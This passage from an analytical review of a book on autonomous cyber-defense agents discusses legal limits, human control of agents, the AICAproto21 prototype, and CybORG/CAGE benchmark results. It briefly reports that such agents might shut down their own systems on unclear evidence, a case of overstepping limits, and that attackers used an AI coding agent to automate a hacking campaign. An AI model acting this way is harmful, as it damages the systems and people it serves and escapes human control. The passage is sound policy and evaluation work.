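| Kott's AICA | For destructive actions, only the agent's own computer | The people responsible for that computer |
| The NSA's Active Cyber Defense | Networks where the tools have been installed | The networks' owners and operators |
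| "Hunt forward" | Networks of foreign partners | The partner country |
| "Defend forward" with agents | Potentially an adversary's network | Nobody on the adversary's side |

Agents that crossed onto an adversary's network would need different safeguards. An agent can delete malware from its own computer without knowing who sent it, but on someone else's network attribution (working out who is responsible) is essential, because attackers often operate through computers hijacked from innocent owners.

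Proportionality would also be harder to judge. In the law of war, it forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The agent might not know what else the target computer does, which could include running hospital equipment.

Visner discusses both problems, as well as the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. A military lawyer could use the manual to advise on a planned operation. But if an agent had to act within seconds, people would need to turn that legal judgment into rules beforehand, and would again struggle to foresee every situation. Visner calls policy on AICA "nascent".

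### Privacy and responsibility

Even an agent that stays on its owner's network may read private messages and files while searching for an intruder. Visner therefore considers consumer privacy law and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. A company that inspects its own computers mainly has to consider privacy law. If a government agency runs the agent or receives its data, the Fourth Amendment may also apply. The book's proposals for agents to share what they observe make this more likely.

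Visner also says that responsibility may shift from users to programmers. This would be a natural result of Ligo and colleagues' approach, since people would make many of the important decisions while designing the agent. Norlander, by contrast, quotes Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the development of the US Navy's nuclear submarines, as saying that people who delegate responsibility keep it.

These views are partly compatible. A commander could be held responsible for the decision to deploy an agent, and its programmers for faults in its design. Blame would be harder to assign if the agent had learned the harmful behavior after delivery, from data that the programmers never saw. The log that Holder and colleagues propose would help investigators find out what happened, but it would not determine who should pay for the damage.

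### The Pentagon's rules

The Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI, which Visner also covers, required systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant, among other things, that people could disengage or deactivate a system that behaved in unintended ways. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a general rule against interfering once the agent has started to respond, and it doesn't help if the agent has lost contact with its operators. Kott does provide for such cases by having the agent, in exceptional circumstances, contact a human controller, switch to a fail-safe mode or even destroy itself.

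The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, does not fill the gap because it exempts autonomous cyberspace capabilities (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress.

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, when the law and policy journal Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

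An AICA on an armed drone would be a difficult case even with the exemption. The directive covers autonomous functions in armed platforms and aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. An agent installed only to defend the drone's computers could still cause such a failure by restarting the wrong program.

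## Prototypes, tests and reception

AICAproto21 was the first agent to follow the AICA Reference Architecture. The working group built it to demonstrate the idea to the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's computer networks. Blakely and colleagues mainly wanted to show that micro-agents could pass information to one another and carry out a response. To finish in a reasonable time, they chose a very simple attack and ran everything in a small simulated network.

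### The 2021 demonstration

The network had a web server as the target, an attacker's computer, an intrusion detection system and a honeypot. The demonstration went as follows:

1. A person at the attacker's computer ran a port scan, which probes a machine to find out which services will accept a connection.
2. Suricata, an existing intrusion detection program, recognized the scan and wrote an alert to a file.
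3. The agent's Collaboration micro-agent read the alert and passed it to the Decision Making Engine.
4. The engine looked up the permitted responses in the Knowledge Base. There was only one, which was to divert the attacker to the honeypot.
5. The engine checked this response against the agent's rules, which allowed everything except interference with the prototype's own internal communications.
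6. The Collaboration micro-agent connected to the web server and added the attacker's address to a list of addresses to divert for 300 seconds.

Anyone who then opened the website from the attacker's computer got the honeypot's imitation of a network storage device.

This shows that the parts of the architecture can work together, but it is very weak evidence that the agent could defend anything. Suricata detected the scan, and the engine had no alternatives to choose from because its static rules prescribed the honeypot for every alert. A false alarm would therefore have diverted an innocent visitor. The Online Learning micro-agent was a placeholder with no working code, and the agent did not cooperate with other agents. The scan did no damage, so the agent had nothing to recover from. Blakely and colleagues call the result a "minimum viable product" and say it is a long way from a full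 AICA.

The prototype's size is another problem. The group built it from containers, packages that include a program and everything it needs to run. Containers made the prototype quick to assemble and easy to move between computers, but running several at once might be too much for a drone. The group tested it only on ordinary Linux machines. Blakely and colleagues leave open whether to rebuild the agent as one lighter program or to put "patrol agents" at key points in a network. Using patrol agents would be easier, but it would not help Kott's isolated vehicle.

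### After the prototype

*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder trial of the agent, at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2022. Each of six teams had to complete a list of objectives, stop the other teams from completing theirs, and watch over a simulated power grid that supplied its network. The organizers gave the prototype to three randomly chosen teams, then compared the teams' own reports and their systems' total uptime.

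This trial was a better test than the demonstration because it had human opponents and a comparison group. But with three teams on each side, differences in skill could easily hide the agent's effect or be mistaken for it. The trial was more useful for finding faults, and the researchers concluded that the agent's automated responses and its interaction with operators both needed work.

The working group published its code under an open-source license that allows companies to use it in their own products. REGARD, a university project, extends AICA with a way to enforce rules of engagement. Slides from CAE Community, a network for cybersecurity education, describe two versions. One applies the rules strictly, while the other applies them more flexibly using a graph neural network, a type of machine learning model for data about connected things. The strict version would be easier to check,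 since a learned model may misjudge situations where a rule matters most. The project's future work includes explaining the agent's decisions and testing the agent on a running system.

The book's other two case studies come from neighboring fields. Trepagnier and Wollaber, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describe a program for front-line units that classifies radio signals and warns when a unit's own transmissions depart from its plan, but leaves any remedy to people. Beling, Sherburne and Horowitz use a fictional weapon system to illustrate "sentinels", heavily secured monitors that look for abnormal behavior in a machine and can switch it to backup parts from a different manufacturer.

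### Crossing the "reality gap"

Musman and Booker worry that what an agent learns in a simulation might not carry over to real systems. In *Testing and Measurements*, Richer and Standen (2023), of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, call this problem the "reality gap", a term from robotics.

Their organization developed CybORG, a training environment with two modes. The simulator is fast and represents the network as a set of states that change with each action. The emulator is slower and runs real operating systems and security tools on virtual machines in the cloud. The designers define every action for both modes, so they can train an agent in the simulator and then run it in the emulator.

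In the first experiment, an attacking agent had to get past one computer to take full control of another, which took at least seven steps. Researchers trained 21 agents by reinforcement learning, and all learned to succeed in the simulator within 10 steps. Each agent then made 10 attempts in the emulator, and 139 of the 210 attempts (66%) succeeded. Almost half of the agents succeeded every time, but four never did.

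Richer and Standen reasonably conclude that the method is feasible. They traced some failures to fixable faults in the simulator or in the emulator's connection to the agent. But even on a network this small, perfect training results were a poor predictor of how any one agent would perform afterward. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about defense, which is harder to score because a defender has to protect a system while keeping it usable.

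The second experiment, CAGE Challenge One, was a public competition to build a defender. The network had three parts: users' computers, the servers that supported them, and an operational area with one critical server. The simulated attacker started with control of a user's computer, which the defender could never fully take back. One version of the attacker knew the layout and went straight for the critical server, while the other explored one part of the network at a time. Harmless user activity made the attacker harder to spot.

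The defender could examine a computer, remove the attacker, restore the computer from a clean copy or set up a decoy service. Removal worked only if the attacker had not yet gained administrator access. The defender started at zero and lost points as follows:

| Event | Points lost per turn |
|---|---|
| The attacker has administrator access to a user's computer or a minor operational one | 0.1 |
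| The attacker has administrator access to a server | 1 |
| The attacker disrupts the critical server | 10 |
| The defender restores any computer | 1 |

Restoring a server therefore loses as many points as leaving the attacker in control of it for one turn. Restoring a user's computer takes 10 turns to make up the points it loses, unless it also keeps the attacker from getting further. These weights reflect one imagined organization, and a hospital or a warship would need different ones. Richer and Standen give the scoring rules but not the competitors' scores.

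They also point out that such research mostly leaves out integrity, meaning whether an attacker has altered data. The challenge did at least require defenders to regain control after a breach instead of ending the game there. That is closer to what Kott wants than a test of whether the agent can keep attackers out.

*Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a report from the Georgetown University research center CSET, similarly calls the abilities of the field's early agents rudimentary and notes that they dealt with fewer variables than the famous programs that play Go or video games. It describes the obstacles as surmountable, given better training environments and more realistic data.

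### What the newer scores measure

CybORG has since become the standard benchmark for autonomous cyber agents, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026). The fourth CAGE challenge is much harder than the first. A team of defenders protects a business network for 500 steps. Each defender sees only part of the network, has limited communication, and shares one score with the others.

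*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, November 2026) examined the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison, both trained by reinforcement learning. Rice and colleagues closely reproduced the defenders' published scores, where nearer zero is better, then ran the defenders against an attacker that takes control of computers faster and spends more of its time doing damage.

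| Defender | Published score | Reproduced score | Score against the more damaging attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −842.76 |

Losses were about six times as high against the second attacker. Some of the increase was unavoidable, because this attacker does more harm against any defender. Still, a good score against the standard attacker gives little assurance about other attackers, including real ones, who don't follow a published script.

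The scores also depend on a penalty that the challenge's published scoring tables omit. The simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a computer, even if the defender is still busy with an earlier action and the simulator discards the order without an error message. Rice and colleagues found that this penalty made up 41.4% of KEEP's losses and about 40 of the 51 points separating the two defenders. H-MARL Expert's lead therefore comes mostly from ordering fewer restorations. That may well be a virtue, since restoring a computer interrupts its users, but it doesn't mean H-MARL Expert is better at stopping the attacker.

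Chance also affects the scores, because both defenders choose their actions partly at random and the official evaluation does not control for this. Two runs of the same defender, each averaged over 100 games, could differ by up to 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard. Training produced even larger differences. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a corrected version of its program, the average scores ranged from about −190 to −317.

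Only 45.6% of KEEP's restorations were correct by its own criterion. An office could probably tolerate many unnecessary restorations, but a drone that kept restarting its flight computer might crash. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Companies already use "playbooks", fixed scripts that isolate or restore a computer without human approval. AICAproto21's single rule was closer to a playbook than to the agent described in the book.

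### Xu's agenda

These benchmarks test one team of defenders against one attacker at a time. Xu considers the larger problem of how to certify many agents working together. He divides the engineering work into six parts: design, implementation, testing and certifying single agents, combining agents into groups, testing and certifying the groups, and deployment. His six research areas are models, architectures, mechanisms, testing and certification, operations, and social, ethical and legal questions.

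Xu considers models the most important area because they would help with every part of the engineering. A model should predict in numbers how secure a network would be with the agents in place, how fast the agents would adapt, how well they would withstand attack, and how far people could trust their decisions. Designers could then use these predictions to compare architectures. Nobody had such a model in 2023, and Xu writes that there was also no accepted specification of what an AICA must do.

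Certifying one agent is difficult because testers can't try every situation and may overlook a threat. Certifying a group is harder because agents can behave unpredictably together, which Ligo and colleagues also warn about. Two agents that each pass every test may still fail when they work together, especially if an attacker has taken over one of them. Xu says researchers understand this problem very little.

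An agent that performs every function is a large program, which is harder to hide, and an attacker who captures it learns the whole design. But very specialized agents are difficult to organize even for simple tasks. When many agents take part in a decision, they decide slowly and their messages may reveal their presence, while a few agents may not observe enough of the network to decide well.

Xu still thinks that AICA could be a "game-changer". In his mathematical models, the connections between computers amplify an attack as it spreads but don't amplify ordinary defenses. Active defenses could remove the attacker's advantage. This benefit presumably depends on agents acting across much of the network, which is somewhat at odds with Kott's wish to keep each agent mostly where it was installed.

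Drawing on the same line of research, Xu warns that under some conditions a network with active defenses can become chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. Defenders might then be unable to measure or predict the security of the network as a whole. The warning comes from a model, not from observing real agents, and Xu says defenders can in principle avoid such conditions. But it implies that adding agents could make a network harder to manage even if each one works properly.

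### Reviews and citations

No independent review of the book appears to exist as of December 2026. The available descriptions come from its publisher and from libraries. Later papers are therefore the best evidence of its influence, but many cite the NATO report, which has nearly the same title and also lists Kott as lead author.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025), a survey, presents the agent's five functions and credits the NATO reference architecture. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) cites the NATO report and three other early papers by Kott and his co-authors. It dates the report to 2023, the year the book came out, so the citation could easily be mistaken for one to the book. CybORG's developers released it in 2021, two years before the book, so its success is not evidence of the book's influence either. The follow-up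 work has had a small audience so far. As of March 2026, the Scopus database listed three citations of the paper on the NATO exercise.

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes existing AICAs for acting mostly on correlations, without a model of what causes what. An attacker could exploit this by using the system's own legitimate tools or a previously unknown weakness. The paper also objects that nothing formally limits how the agents investigate, so they might shut down their own system when the evidence is unclear. The system it proposes learns a causal model and restricts the agent to approved paths of investigation.

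The first objection does not apply to everything in the book. ARCR, for instance, plans with an explicit model of what each action does to the network. The second objection is more convincing, because the contributors knew an agent could do this kind of damage, but AICAproto21's only safeguard protected the prototype's own communications.

### Defense agents in 2026

The book's discussion of learning mostly concerns programs trained for a particular defensive task. Since then, many researchers have turned to large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can use software tools. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) was the first study to combine them with reinforcement-learning agents in the fourth CAGE challenge, and examined the reasoning behind the language models' choices. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) describes a "reasoning core"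 that uses tools and memory to form theories about an attacker's intentions and propose a response. This design resembles Kott's loop of sensing, planning, acting and learning, with a general-purpose reasoner at the center.

Such agents could help with two problems the book raises. Their broad knowledge makes them less dependent on scarce records of attacks, and they can explain a decision in ordinary language, although the explanation may not give the real reason. Their size is a drawback. Trepagnier and Wollaber used GPT-3, an early language model, as an example of how neural networks can become too large for the computers available at the front line.

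In March 2026, the White House promised in a cyber strategy to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defense and disruption, Just Security reported. Attackers were already using such agents, and in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to automate most of a campaign against about 30 targets.

The US Army is one of the few organizations to have described its defense agents publicly. In August 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, said that 17 teams, which included AI agents, searched the Pentagon's network for threats every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. In about 45 days, a task force of about 8 to 10 people had created agents that imitated human working methods. The task force avoided the leading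 commercial models, partly because of their cost.

Eubank's command has not given its agents the independence that Kott proposed. People set limits for them every day and remain responsible for every decision about risk. DefenseScoop quoted Eubank as saying, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." He called the balance a "delicate dance" because the agents work so much faster than people. Ligo and colleagues argued against human approval during an attack for the same reason. The Army's agents also work on a large network with staff to supervise them, so their use does not test Kott's case for a lone agent on a vehicle.

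Researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point think the use of agents is growing faster than the means of controlling them. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues write that technical robustness, trust between people and AI, and governance all remain underdeveloped. Xu's 2023 list also included all three.
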